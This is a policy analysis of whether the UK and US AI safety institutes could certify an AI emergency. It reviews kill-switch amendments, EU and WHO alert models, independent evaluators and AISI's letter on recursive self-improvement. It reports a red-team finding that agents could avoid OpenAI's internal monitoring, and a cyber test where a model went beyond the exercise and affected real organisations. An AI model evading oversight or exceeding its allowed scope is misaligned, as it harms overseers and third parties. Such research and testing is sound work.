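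But the Tony Blair Institute makes this argument only against giving AISI power over companies. It still wants Parliament to establish AISI by statute, as an arm's-length body with operational freedom and limited political control. As a warning, it cites the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a British government unit that was less effective because it never gained its planned independence. Its suggested model is the National Data Guardian, which has statutory independence from the health department but only issues guidance. The paper also supports turning developers' voluntary safety commitments into legal duties. A body modelled on the Guardian could keep companies' trust and still have legal protection from ministers. AISI currently has neither power over companies nor that protection, and only the lack of power helps it win cooperation.

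Cavanaugh and Camilleri reply that developers' goodwill is "no longer certain". They point out that AISI lost early access to new American models for 17 days in autumn 2026 after a request from the White House. A developer may be happy with AISI and still withdraw if a more powerful government asks it to. A developer's own interests also give it the most reason to withdraw when the institute most needs to see its model. Testing that finds a few weaknesses before a launch is useful to the company, but a certificate that its model has created an emergency could stop the launch.

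A certificate gains weight when rules elsewhere refer to it, but each rule that threatens developers gives them another reason to treat the institute as a regulator, whatever its formal status. The Drought Monitor rarely has this problem because most farmers want a drought designation, which brings them loans.

The terrorism threat level suggests a partial solution. Its consequences fall mainly on those who need protection, such as hospitals and businesses, which review their defences when the level rises. A government could attach similar consequences to an AI certificate and leave any order against the developer to a separate body with its own legal powers. Developers would then have less to fear from the institute, though its finding might still lead to such an order. This would work best for dangers that others can defend against, such as a model that makes cyberattacks easier. If a company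 were losing control of a system on its own computers, warning hospitals and banks would not be enough, and somebody would need the power to make the company stop.

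## The case that the power must rest on a statute or with another body

The government needs a law to order a company to stop, and many people who want it to have that power think an emergency certificate needs a law too. Developers can withdraw voluntary access and ministers can drop a policy, but a statute could require the developer to open its records, the institute to report and the minister to reply. Other critics would let AISI and CAISI test models but want someone else to decide whether there is an emergency, such as ministers advised by the security agencies, or evaluators outside government.

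### The powers Britain lacks

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that works on extreme risks, published *Preparing for AI security incidents* on 30 September 2025. Its main claim, as Gevao summarises it in *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, an article for the law firm Burges Salmon, is that the government lacks the powers it would need to intervene in an AI crisis. Britain's safeguards consist largely of voluntary commitments by AI companies, which the centre calls "imperfect and fragile". It wants an AI bill that would let the government demand information from these companies, direct what they do and restrict access to their models during a crisis. TIME gave a terrorist attack and the disruption of critical infrastructure as examples of when the government would use such powers.

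The claim is a little too strong, because emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act could already do much of this. But ministers would have to write them during the crisis, and companies could not prepare for them beforehand. With a standing power, a developer would know in advance who might contact it and what it would have to hand over.

The centre models its plan on British policy for biological threats, with four aims: anticipation, prevention, preparation and response. Anticipation would help a certifier most. Under that aim, the government would secure information about threats from the most capable models, and companies would have a separate duty to report serious incidents. The emergency powers would help less, because they would apply only once an acute incident was under way.

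### The "kill switch" amendment

In 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel, with the campaign group ControlAI, proposed an amendment to add a power of this kind to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the security rules for essential services and their suppliers. According to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems*, 11 MPs supported it, including George Freeman, a former Conservative science minister. The amendment would have let regulations give the Secretary of State "last-resort powers" to order the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems they run, in an "AI security or operational emergency".

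UK Parliament's *Alex Sobel's amendment* (2026) defines such an emergency as one in which the Secretary of State has reasonable grounds to believe two things. The first is that an AI system used or deployed by a data centre, whether or not it acted autonomously, caused or contributed to a compromise of the security or operation of a relevant network or information system. The second is that the compromise poses a "catastrophic risk", meaning a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national security or defence, or severe and large-scale harm to human life.

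This trigger is narrower than the publicity suggested. A system counts as "used or deployed" only if a substantial number of people in the UK, or the operators of essential services, can use it. A model that a developer keeps for its own research would not count, however dangerous it was. A dangerous capability alone would also not trigger the power before something had gone wrong. Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder, said on X that the power would also help if somebody were developing superintelligent AI in Britain, but the definition does not seem to cover that. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* emphasises that the text defines superintelligence, but the term appears only in a list of subjects that the Secretary of State would have to cover in six-monthly reports to Parliament.

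Under the amendment, which does not mention AISI, the Secretary of State alone would decide whether to order a shutdown, without needing an expert finding. Within seven days of an order, the minister would have to give Parliament the reasons and try to arrange a debate in each House.

The amendment also gives data centre operators a right to go to the High Court, which could confirm, change or cancel the requirements or order compensation. This right applies to a separate power, which would let officials close premises or turn off systems when an operator had broken the rules on preparing for a shutdown, such as those on installing the necessary equipment and holding regular exercises. A company that wanted to contest the shutdown order itself would presumably have to seek ordinary judicial review. In either case a judge might ask what the minister's reasonable grounds were, and a finding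 from AISI would be an obvious answer. A statute can therefore make expert evidence valuable without requiring it, because ministers will want it when they have to defend a decision in court.

The Commons passed the bill on 16 June 2026 without the amendment. Peers took up the idea in September, calling it a "vital safety net" (Fadilpašić, *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*, 2026). The Cabinet Office then rejected it. A spokesperson told the BBC that blocking a model in Britain would not stop people from developing or misusing it elsewhere (Slashdot, *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*, 2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, also thought switching off access would do little to protect people in Britain from superintelligent systems built in the United States.

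This objection is strong when the danger is a foreign company losing control of its own system. It is much weaker when a model running in a British data centre is attacking British hospitals, which is close to the case the amendment describes. Shutting down the data centre might stop that attack, though it would not end the threat for good.

### What the government proposed instead

The government was open to other powers. A week before the BBC's report, Howse (2026) wrote in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* that ministers were exploring ways to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious risks to national security.

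Its own amendments in the Lords support the same conclusion. One, in UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments* (2026), would let the Secretary of State order providers of essential services to stop using goods or services from a particular supplier, including a foreign company. The minister would have to consider that their use created, or could create, a risk to national security, and that the order was necessary and proportionate. If an AI model counts as a service here, as it presumably does, a minister could make power companies and hospitals stop using one.

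This would be a kill switch for the users of a model, and it would also need no expert finding. The minister would normally consult the provider and the supplier first, but could skip this on grounds of national security and forbid them to reveal that the order existed. If the minister had acted on AISI's advice, the public might never learn of the advice or the order. A companion amendment would let the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, the senior minister in the Cabinet Office, use the same powers. The department responsible for AISI could then receive a warning and act on it.

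In October the government went further, announcing in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that it would explore strengthening the bill against AI risks to essential services, including loss of control, and look at how to identify and report near misses. Narayan was by then promising to "legislate wherever necessary". In February the minister had declined an opposition MP's proposal for reporting rules for incidents involving AI, as the committee debate in TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15* (2026) records.

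An amendment followed on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a way to help the government learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, with the details left to later regulations. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes a much broader government clause from the same month. It would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, make them run their own tests and penalise those that refused. A developer could be covered as a "critical supplier" if a British energy company or data centre used its model.

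On paper, a clause like this would give the government most of the access a certifier needs. Smith objects that Parliament would have very little time to examine it, and that Britain depends on American and Chinese models which their makers could withhold. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the US. These figures show that companies hold models back from some markets, but not that a power to inspect would make the problem much worse, since Britain had no law on frontier models when those delays occurred.

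### Two years of promises to AISI

If ministers were given the powers, AISI would still be a team that they could move, rename or close. Labour came to office in July 2024 having promised binding regulation for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. The King's Speech that month repeated the aim in vaguer language and named no AI bill. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, told a Financial Times conference that legislation would come within a year, making the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding and turning the institute into an arm's-length body.

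The year passed without a bill. In June 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed it in favour of a larger bill that would also cover copyright. When the Centre for Long-Term Resilience published its recommendations that autumn, the government had still not announced the bill's scope or when it would consult on it, as Gevao notes.

MPs and peers have since tried to use the cyber bill to give the institute a role in law. One Commons amendment, in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), would have required the team that receives reports of cyber incidents to send AISI, within 72 hours, technical information about incidents that materially involved machine learning. An amendment in UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* would have required some digital service providers to follow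 AISI's guidance. In September Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed a clause to give the institute "standards, inspection and enforcement powers".

The 72-hour rule would give AISI evidence without making it a regulator, and companies would have little reason to resent it. Lord Clement-Jones's clause would give AISI power over companies, and the Tony Blair Institute feared that such power would make it lose companies' trust. Neither proposal alone would guarantee AISI's independence from ministers, which was the part of Kyle's promise that mattered most for an unwelcome warning. As of December 2026, AISI has no statute of its own.

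### Bills to authorise CAISI

Congress has also been slow to give the American institute a legal basis. In 2024 committees in both chambers approved bills to do so, the Senate's Future of AI Innovation Act and the House's AI Advancement and Reliability Act, but neither became law before that Congress ended in January 2025. Five months later the commerce secretary was able to change the institute's name and mission without congressional approval.

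Obernolte's AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026 is a second attempt, after the first got no further than a committee vote. Support for authorising the centre does not divide neatly by party. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, also regrets that the centre lacks authorisation. Support from both parties matters because many Republicans distrusted the centre when it was a Biden administration project, and a statute that only one party wanted might not last.

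Authorising the centre in statute would give it a legal basis and a mission that a commerce secretary could not rewrite. It would not by itself require developers to show the centre their models. Congress would have to require that separately, and that is a harder vote to win. Some senators want to give compulsory testing to another department. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would make developers of the most advanced models take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy. A developer that deployed such a model without taking part would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

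The department has the weapons expertise that CAISI borrows, but it would have to build most of CAISI's other skills. Moving the tests there would solve the problem of access but not the problem of political control, because the department's secretary serves the same president as the commerce secretary.

### The European Union's qualified alert

European law already has a procedure in which experts raise an alarm and officials decide what to do. The EU's AI Act sets up a scientific panel of experts, and a regulation of March 2025 allows it up to 60 members. They must be independent of AI developers, declare their interests publicly and take no instructions from anyone.

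Under Article 90, the panel may send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the most capable models. It can do so when it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at Union level or meets the legal test for systemic risk, which brings stricter duties. The alert must identify a contact at the developer, describe the facts and give the panel's reasons.

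The Commission may then use its powers to investigate. It can demand documents and obtain access to the model to evaluate it, either itself or through appointed experts. If it finds a serious risk, it can ask the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

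Under the Act's timetable, Article 90 and the Commission's power to impose these fines began to apply on 2 August 2026. The procedure is too new to have much of a record, but several of the objections to AISI and CAISI do not apply to it, because the panel is established in law, it can raise an alert without an official's request, and the body that receives the alert can compel a company to respond.

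But an alert is much weaker than a certificate of emergency. "Reason to suspect" is a low threshold, which suits a step that only opens an inquiry. Article 90 does not oblige the Commission to act on an alert or publish it. The panel also has no right of its own to access models. It can ask the Commission to request information from a developer, but the Commission may refuse. The Act also allows for dialogue with the developer before the Commission takes its strongest measures, which is sensible for a suspected defect but perhaps too slow for a system that is out of control.

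### The World Health Organization's emergency committee

The World Health Organization (WHO) has much more experience separating advice from decisions. Its rules come from the International Health Regulations, a treaty that binds almost every country. They define a "public health emergency of international concern" as an extraordinary event that puts other countries at risk through the international spread of disease and may require a coordinated response.

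The treaty gives the decision to WHO's Director-General, who must first convene an emergency committee of outside experts. The Director-General has to consider the committee's advice along with the scientific evidence, information from the affected country and an assessment of the risk of spread.

Mpox, a viral disease related to smallpox, tested this arrangement in 2022. The committee first met in June, as cases spread in countries that had rarely seen the disease, and advised against declaring an emergency. It met again on 21 July but could not agree, with nine members opposed to a declaration and six in favour. Two days later Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, the Director-General, declared an emergency anyway. By then countries had reported more than 16,000 cases.

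When the committee split over the new coronavirus in Wuhan in January 2020, Tedros had instead waited a week, until it met again and supported a declaration. In both years WHO told the public that the experts disagreed, so outsiders could judge his choice.

An AI law could copy this by requiring a prime minister to ask AISI for advice within a fixed time and publish as much of it as security allowed. The prime minister could still disagree with the advice, but would have to do so openly. The mpox case also shows that a decision-maker can act even when the expert body is divided. This would matter for AI, where experts disagree about how much a test result means.

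Some parts of the WHO model would be harder to copy. The Director-General chooses the committee's members and decides when to convene them, so unlike the EU's panel, the committee cannot raise an alarm on its own initiative. WHO also gets some of its evidence because the treaty requires countries to notify it within 24 hours of assessing that an event may be an international emergency. Countries sometimes delay, but they break the treaty when they do, whereas a developer in Britain that keeps quiet about a dangerous model breaks no comparable rule. Finally, the treaty ensures that someone will make an official decision, but a declaration leads only to recommendations, which governments can ignore.

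### Leaving the finding to ministers and security agencies

The second view is that the institutes should supply evidence and leave the finding to someone with better standing to make it. Sobel's amendment and the government's amendments both take this approach by having the Secretary of State make the finding. Ministers answer to Parliament and can weigh a technical risk against the consequences of shutting down a service, a judgment that AISI, as an unelected body, has no mandate to make.

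Ministers would need advice, and security agencies are used to giving it about threats they can't discuss in public. Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 8th January 2026* (2026) records a Lords debate prompted by the MI5 head's warning about potential future risks from autonomous AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control". Unlike AISI's leaders, the head of MI5 has a statutory right to take such a warning straight to the prime minister.

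One amendment to the cyber bill would have made a security agency's finding binding. It required the government to keep a register of foreign powers that threaten Britain's critical networks, including every state that GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, had confirmed as a threat. A minister could have added other states. MPs voted the proposal down, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. Its wording is still a useful template because it obliges a minister to act on an agency's judgment but attaches only a mild consequence to that judgment.

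The weakness of this option is that intelligence agencies study people and states, while the evidence about a model comes from testing it. MI5 could establish that a terrorist group was trying to use a model to make a weapon, but it would have to ask AISI whether the model was good enough to help. When the danger is a company losing control of its own system, there may be no hostile group for an intelligence agency to watch. The minister would then be relying on AISI's finding, presented under another agency's name.

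The other difficulty is secrecy. An intelligence agency's warning may rest on sources that nobody outside government can examine, so the public would have to trust it. JTAC has earned that trust on terrorism over two decades, but no agency has yet had time to earn it on AI.

### Independent evaluators

Evaluators outside government are harder for ministers to silence, and in autumn 2026 they gained access that few governments have had. Anthropic announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access much like an employee's. It compared them to the examiners regulators place inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI announced in November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that it had agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.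 Each evaluator works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

Such access can reveal things that tests of a finished model would miss. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, which METR published in October, reports several ways an agent could avoid being monitored. When the work began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and reward. It has since begun to monitor every such run for its most capable models. Anyone trying to certify a loss of control inside a company would want this kind of knowledge.

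The same report shows why an evaluator would struggle to act as a certifier. It described OpenAI's system as it stood on 21 July but came out on 22 October. Three months is reasonable for careful research, but an emergency might be over by then. OpenAI could also lengthen the wait by using its right to ask for a delay, and it would be most likely to do so when a finding was most alarming.

An evaluator that is independent of government can also still depend on companies. Anthropic and OpenAI give METR access voluntarily, and no law prevents them from ending it. An evaluator has no right to see classified intelligence, so it might know what a model can do without knowing that a hostile state had stolen it. It also has no public duty to warn anyone. If two evaluators disagreed, a minister would have to decide which one to believe.

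The Federation of American Scientists' proposal for an evaluation clearinghouse could help with that last problem. If one body collected results from the companies, the institutes and outside evaluators, officials could see where the testers agreed. A finding that METR, Apollo Research and AISI had each reached separately would be much harder to dismiss than one from any of them alone. A government would also find it harder to suppress, because it could not control everyone who knew. But a clearinghouse could collect only what its members were free to share, so companies' rights to redact and delay would limit it too.

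Evaluators therefore look more useful as witnesses than as certifiers. They could confirm or contradict an institute's finding, and speak up if ministers kept the institute quiet. Parliament or Congress could strengthen this role without giving evaluators any power over companies, by protecting their right to publish a warning about serious danger even if their contracts forbade it.

### How much a statute could fix

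A certifier needs a threshold to apply, and a statute is one place to set it. The *UK ASI Security Bill*, drafted by the campaign ControlAI, lists "precursor skills" that would suggest a system was approaching superintelligence. They include breaking into computer networks, manipulating people and acquiring money, all without human help. The Secretary of State would have to write these into regulations. A list like this would give AISI something definite to test for, and regulations are easier to update than an act. But if AISI cannot reliably measure how well a model manipulates people, a statutory duty to do so would not make the results accurate, however confidently AISI reported them.

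The largest gap in a British statute would be foreign models. In the June debate Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, reminded ministers that the US government had recently withdrawn foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Fable 5. Parliament can tell an American company to admit British inspectors, but if the White House tells it not to, the company will almost certainly obey the White House. Britain could threaten to exclude the company's models from its market, but by then the company might already have withdrawn them. An American statute would avoid this problem with American developers, which make the strongest models, but not with Chinese ones.

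Even at home, the effect of a statute depends on what it provides. An act that only established AISI as a public body would protect it from sudden abolition but would not give it access or a duty to speak. Parliament could also repeal the act, and a hostile government could slash the institute's funding without amending it.

| Defect | Would a statute cure it? | What the law could do, or why it would fail |
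|---|---|---|
| No right to see models held at home | Yes | Oblige developers to give access and report incidents, with penalties for refusal |
| Insecure existence and leadership | Largely | Fix the institute's mission and protect its head from dismissal, though ministers would still influence its budget |
| No duty to publish a warning | Yes | Require a finding within a set time, with a public version that leaves out dangerous details |
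| Models held abroad | Mostly not | A foreign developer can leave the market, and its own government can forbid it to cooperate |
| Weak tests | No | Money and access may help researchers to improve them, but a legal duty does not make a measurement reliable |
| A leader who ignores the finding | No | The law can demand a public reply, which raises the cost of ignoring a warning, but it cannot supply the judgment to act well |

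## Whether a warning without legal force moves a government

On 29 November 2026 the two directors of AISI wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to warn that AI might be advancing too fast for people to control. No AI institute has come closer to certifying an emergency. The law did not require AISI to write or Burnham to reply. The next day he read parts of the letter aloud to MPs and asked the institute to publish it.

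### What the letter told Burnham

Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, directors of the AI Security Institute, signed the four-page letter. It was mainly about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little or no human involvement. *Burnham* (Self, 2026), a Politics.co.uk article, quotes them as writing that AI companies already use AI to build their next models, "with evidence that this is accelerating development". They did not claim that recursive self-improvement had begun, and they wrote that how far the process would go was "highly uncertain". Burnham read that passage to MPs, and the MP Liam Byrne (2026) reproduces it in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

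De Zoete and Burnikell were firmer about safety. They wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable evidence the techniques will be good enough for much more capable systems, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). This claim is easier to defend than a forecast because it only requires knowing the state of the research.

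The letter also gave figures on hacking, which Woollacott (2026) reports in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. The length of cyber task that AI could complete by itself had been doubling every eight months, but by February it was doubling in under five months, and the strongest models since then have improved faster still. Task length nearly triples in a year if it doubles every eight months, and grows more than fivefold if it doubles every five. AISI had published much the same trend in May, so this part of the letter was not new.

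De Zoete and Burnikell said they were "highly uncertain" but believed that, if nothing changed, AI systems "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". Read literally, this is compatible with thinking that the danger is fairly unlikely. But they wrote before they had proof because, they warned, clear evidence of a sharp acceleration "may only become available once it is already under way".

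On the day the letter came out, the AI Security Institute (AISI) also published its *Technical primer*, which explains how AI could contribute to its own development. AI agents now write code, repair research software and run experiments. In some projects they also propose and test their own ideas, though people still set the priorities and judge the results. Better AI can do more research, which in turn produces better AI. According to the primer, progress could slow down as well as speed up. If it speeds up, researchers may not have time to measure what each model can do and test safeguards before the next one arrives.

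### From Saturday's calls to Monday's announcements

Burnham had spoken to two company heads on Saturday 28 November, the day before the letter's date. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he pressed Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind on what they were seeing in their own research, how worried they were and what governments should do. He planned to speak to Sam Altman of OpenAI in the following days.

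On Monday afternoon Burnham gave evidence to the Liaison Committee, made up of the House of Commons select committee chairs, which questions the prime minister. Byrne asked about companies using AI to improve AI without humans in the loop. Burnham replied that he had received AISI's letter the day before, and that Monday should be "the start of a new conversation about AI". The government put AISI's letter online that afternoon and added Burnham's two-page *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI* (2026) in the evening.

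He announced a new AI Cabinet Committee, a group of ministers that he will chair himself, and called for international agreement on four "guardrails":

- People can keep AI doing what they want, tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open with governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
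- AI serves good purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

Burnham wants the G20 group of large economies to adopt a "Manchester Compact" on AI while Britain holds its presidency in 2027. The leaders' summit is in November that year, and he accepted that the world could not wait until then to act. AISI will publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. This gives the institute more work and a bigger audience, but no new powers. Burnham asked the companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, which they can decline.

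Burnham told MPs that it was "not all doom" and that he did not want to be alarmist, but he also said the world was approaching "a dangerous tipping point", which is stronger than the institute's conclusion about what could happen. Press reports differ on who said that recursive self-improvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". Reuters attributes the words to the letter, while the Associated Press, in ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), attributes them to Burnham. JTAC's terrorism levels avoid this confusion because a minister who announces "severe" cannot easily make it sound like "critical". AISI has no such scale, so Burnham could choose how alarming to make its warning sound.

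### How much was already under way

Much of the prime minister's policy was older than the letter, so a body with no powers did not change all of it in a day. On 22 September, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the plan for a global agreement. A day later, *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency* (Koopman, 2026) reported Burnham's view that governments, not technology companies, must take the biggest decisions about AI. Byrne says that his committee's report on AI safety, published a fortnight before the hearing, set out many of the principles that Burnham adopted.

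Burnham also had a more immediate reason to talk about AI. The week before, a cyberattack had forced the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits, to take services offline. He told MPs that the attack's speed and nature suggested the attackers had used AI tools. The National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

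| Announced or restated on 30 November | What came before | Likely effect of the letter |
|---|---|---|
| G20 agreement on AI | Plan public since September | Added urgency at most |
| Four guardrails | Similar principles in a committee report in mid-November | Unclear |
| AI Cabinet Committee | No 10 presented it as new | Possible, but one day is very short notice |
| Investigation of the DWP attack and review of government cyber defences | The attack itself | Little |
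| £500 million for testing AI and for cyber defences, schools, hospitals and councils | Already in the Budget | None |

One day is also a misleading measure of how fast the government reacted. Burnham's office traced his view to conversations with AISI and the heads of AI companies "over recent days", so he had spoken to the institute before it sent the letter. Officials would have struggled to prepare a cabinet committee, four guardrails and a technical primer between Sunday and Monday afternoon. More likely, AISI and Downing Street planned the letter and its publication together, and the letter put on record advice that Burnham had already heard. This is not improper, but a government surprised by a warning would probably take longer to respond.

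Others had also given this warning before the institute did. In July more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research, according to IFP. Their letter claimed that the companies were close to fully automating the research. In late September leading AI researchers publicly warned of an "intelligence explosion" (Olson, 2026, *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*). In early November the nonprofit evaluator METR published an investigation of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

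When Burnham wanted to show MPs that the danger was serious, he quoted AISI. Much of the substance of its warning was already public, and METR had looked more deeply into one company. But AISI is the government's own expert body, so a prime minister can present its judgment as official advice, which he could not do with a warning from outside government. This is the best evidence in the episode that AISI can have authority without legal powers.

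### Reactions in Parliament, the industry and Washington

The letter has not brought a British law on frontier AI noticeably closer. On 2 December, Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that the government would seek common international standards before introducing dedicated legislation at home, despite pressure in Parliament for stronger oversight. The government did promise an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, but the amendment would only commit it to reviewing whether the bill's rules should cover government services.

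The warning did attract press coverage. The Week ran an explainer on Burnham's powers (Barker, 2026, *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*), and by 4 December journalists were asking how the parties differed (PoliticsHome, 2026, *Where Are The Political Dividing Lines Being Drawn On AI?*). In Denmark, *De ved mest om AI-sikkerhed i verden* ("They know the most about AI safety in the world"; Fischer-Nielsen, 2026) reported that the letter had raised eyebrows around the world. The article also describes Burnham's government as having been more lenient on AI than the rest of Europe, which makes his change of tone more notable.

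AI companies said a lot that week about slowing down, but they were mostly making their own arguments. Amodei published a second essay on pacing AI development, which listed five things that legislation should include and described steps Anthropic had already taken. OpenAI released figures on how well its models predict text and suggested using that measure to track progress. The opening summary of *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026), an issue of a widely read weekly AI newsletter, covers both but does not mention AISI's letter. The companies may well have read the letter, but it did not oblige any of them to slow down, share a model or report an incident.

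The Associated Press contrasted Burnham's warning with President Donald Trump's priority of winning the AI race against China. In September, before the letter, Trump had posted that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. His post shows the opposition a Manchester Compact might face, but not what Trump thought of AISI's evidence.

### Why the letter was not a certificate

A certificate needs stated criteria and a yes-or-no finding, and the letter's conclusion had neither. De Zoete and Burnikell wrote that capabilities "could" outrun control, but they gave no date and did not say how large the gap would have to be to count as an emergency. Their claim will not have been wrong even if AI is still safely under control in 2028. If it is not, a minister could say that they never announced an emergency.

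A certificate on the same subject might state that AI capabilities at a named company had improved at twice their earlier rate for three months, mainly because AI was doing AI research, and that this met a condition the Cabinet Office had published in advance. Anthropic already has a similar threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company will treat progress as "dramatically accelerated" when two conditions hold. Overall progress must be, or be expected to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. The speed-up must also plausibly come from AI automating research rather than from extra computing power or other inputs.

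People can still disagree about whether criteria have been met. Anthropic said in its stock market flotation documents that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its investigation or see the unredacted report, thinks the published evidence shows that Anthropic has already crossed it. But they disagree about a definite threshold, so better measurements could show who is right, whereas De Zoete and Burnikell's conclusion cannot be checked that way.

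Anthropic's threshold also measures only acceleration, so AISI would need a separate argument that the acceleration amounted to an emergency. The obvious yes-or-no condition would be recursive self-improvement itself, which the primer defines as fully automated AI research. Even this is hard to apply: in Jackson's *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, the Institute for Security and Technology, an American nonprofit, is still asking how to distinguish it from routine AI development. The condition might also be met too late. According to the primer, partial automation could already speed up progress beyond what testers can keep up with, so a useful certificate would need an earlier threshold, such as one based on the pace of progress or the share of research that AI does.

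The letter would also have been a weak basis for emergency regulations. The Civil Contingencies Act requires that an emergency at least be "about to occur", and a highly uncertain belief about what could happen on the current course does not show that. Burnham's decision not to declare an emergency is therefore poor evidence that governments ignore institutes without powers.

### What one receptive prime minister can show

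The episode shows that an institute without statutory powers can get a serious but uncertain warning to a head of government, who may repeat it in public almost at once, caveats included. The letter probably also made it harder for Burnham to drop the subject, since MPs can now quote his own experts to him.

This case shows much less about how a government would respond to an unwelcome warning. Burnham already wanted an international agreement on AI, and the letter gave him a good argument for one. Agreeing with it was easy for him because he did not have to shut down a popular service, confront an American company or admit to a mistake. CAISI could send an equally careful letter to a president who saw no need for guardrails and get no response.

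Burnham also decided whether the public would see the letter. If he had kept it private and nobody had leaked it, MPs could not have asked about it and newspapers could not have reported it. AISI influenced public debate partly through its expertise and partly because he was willing to share the result.

A harder test would be a letter in which AISI advised a prime minister to take expensive action within days. Suppose AISI found that a model which hospitals and banks rely on was helping attackers break into their systems, and advised the government to restrict it. Ministers would have to decide whether to accept a large, immediate cost on the institute's judgment, while the developer probably disputed the evidence. Burnham's response in November gives some reason to expect that he would read such a letter quickly, but very little indication of what he would do next.

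## Whether the institutes can see what they would have to certify

In their letter to Burnham, de Zoete and Burnikell warned that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration in AI might come only after it had begun. The developers' staff would see that evidence first, in what an unreleased model could do or how much faster their own research was going. AISI and CAISI would find out if the company chose to tell them. In autumn 2026, AISI learned that the White House could persuade companies to share less with it.

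### What developers agree to show

Both institutes depend on voluntary access, which a developer can refuse or withdraw without penalty. OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have agreed to let AISI test models before release, according to the think tank CEPA. CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, made its first agreements in August 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic promised it access to major new models before and after release. Agreements in 2026 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI brought the total to five developers.

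This access can include models without their usual safeguards. In summer 2026 AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards used on Anthropic's generally available models. The institute asked the model to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, and left it connected to the internet. In nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). With the safeguards on, testers might never have seen this. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* cautions that such results do not apply directly to ordinary customers' use. The results matter more to a certifier, because the developer's own staff or someone who stole the model could also run it without safeguards.

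The agreements are weaker on timing. The 2024 announcement promised access before release but did not promise a minimum notice period, so the developer decides when to share a model. An institute that receives a model shortly before launch has to skip some tests. Testing a model also reveals little about how the developer itself uses it.

If a developer refuses, the institute can complain and a minister can call the company. *Guardrails for growth*, which the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published on 18 November 2026, concludes that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the government's assessment of a model differs from the company's.

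The institutes need no agreement to test a model that anyone can download. In July 2026 AISI and CAISI jointly assessed Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and found that it trailed the leading American closed models at hacking. But they could do this only after Moonshot released it, and neither institute has a comparable view of the models Chinese developers are still building.

### Seventeen days without early access

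Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without giving it to AISI first. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the first time the company had left the institute out of its pre-release testing, and that similar American organisations did get access. Anthropic offered the model, which has relaxed safeguards, only to approved partners, so AISI could not test it as an ordinary customer.

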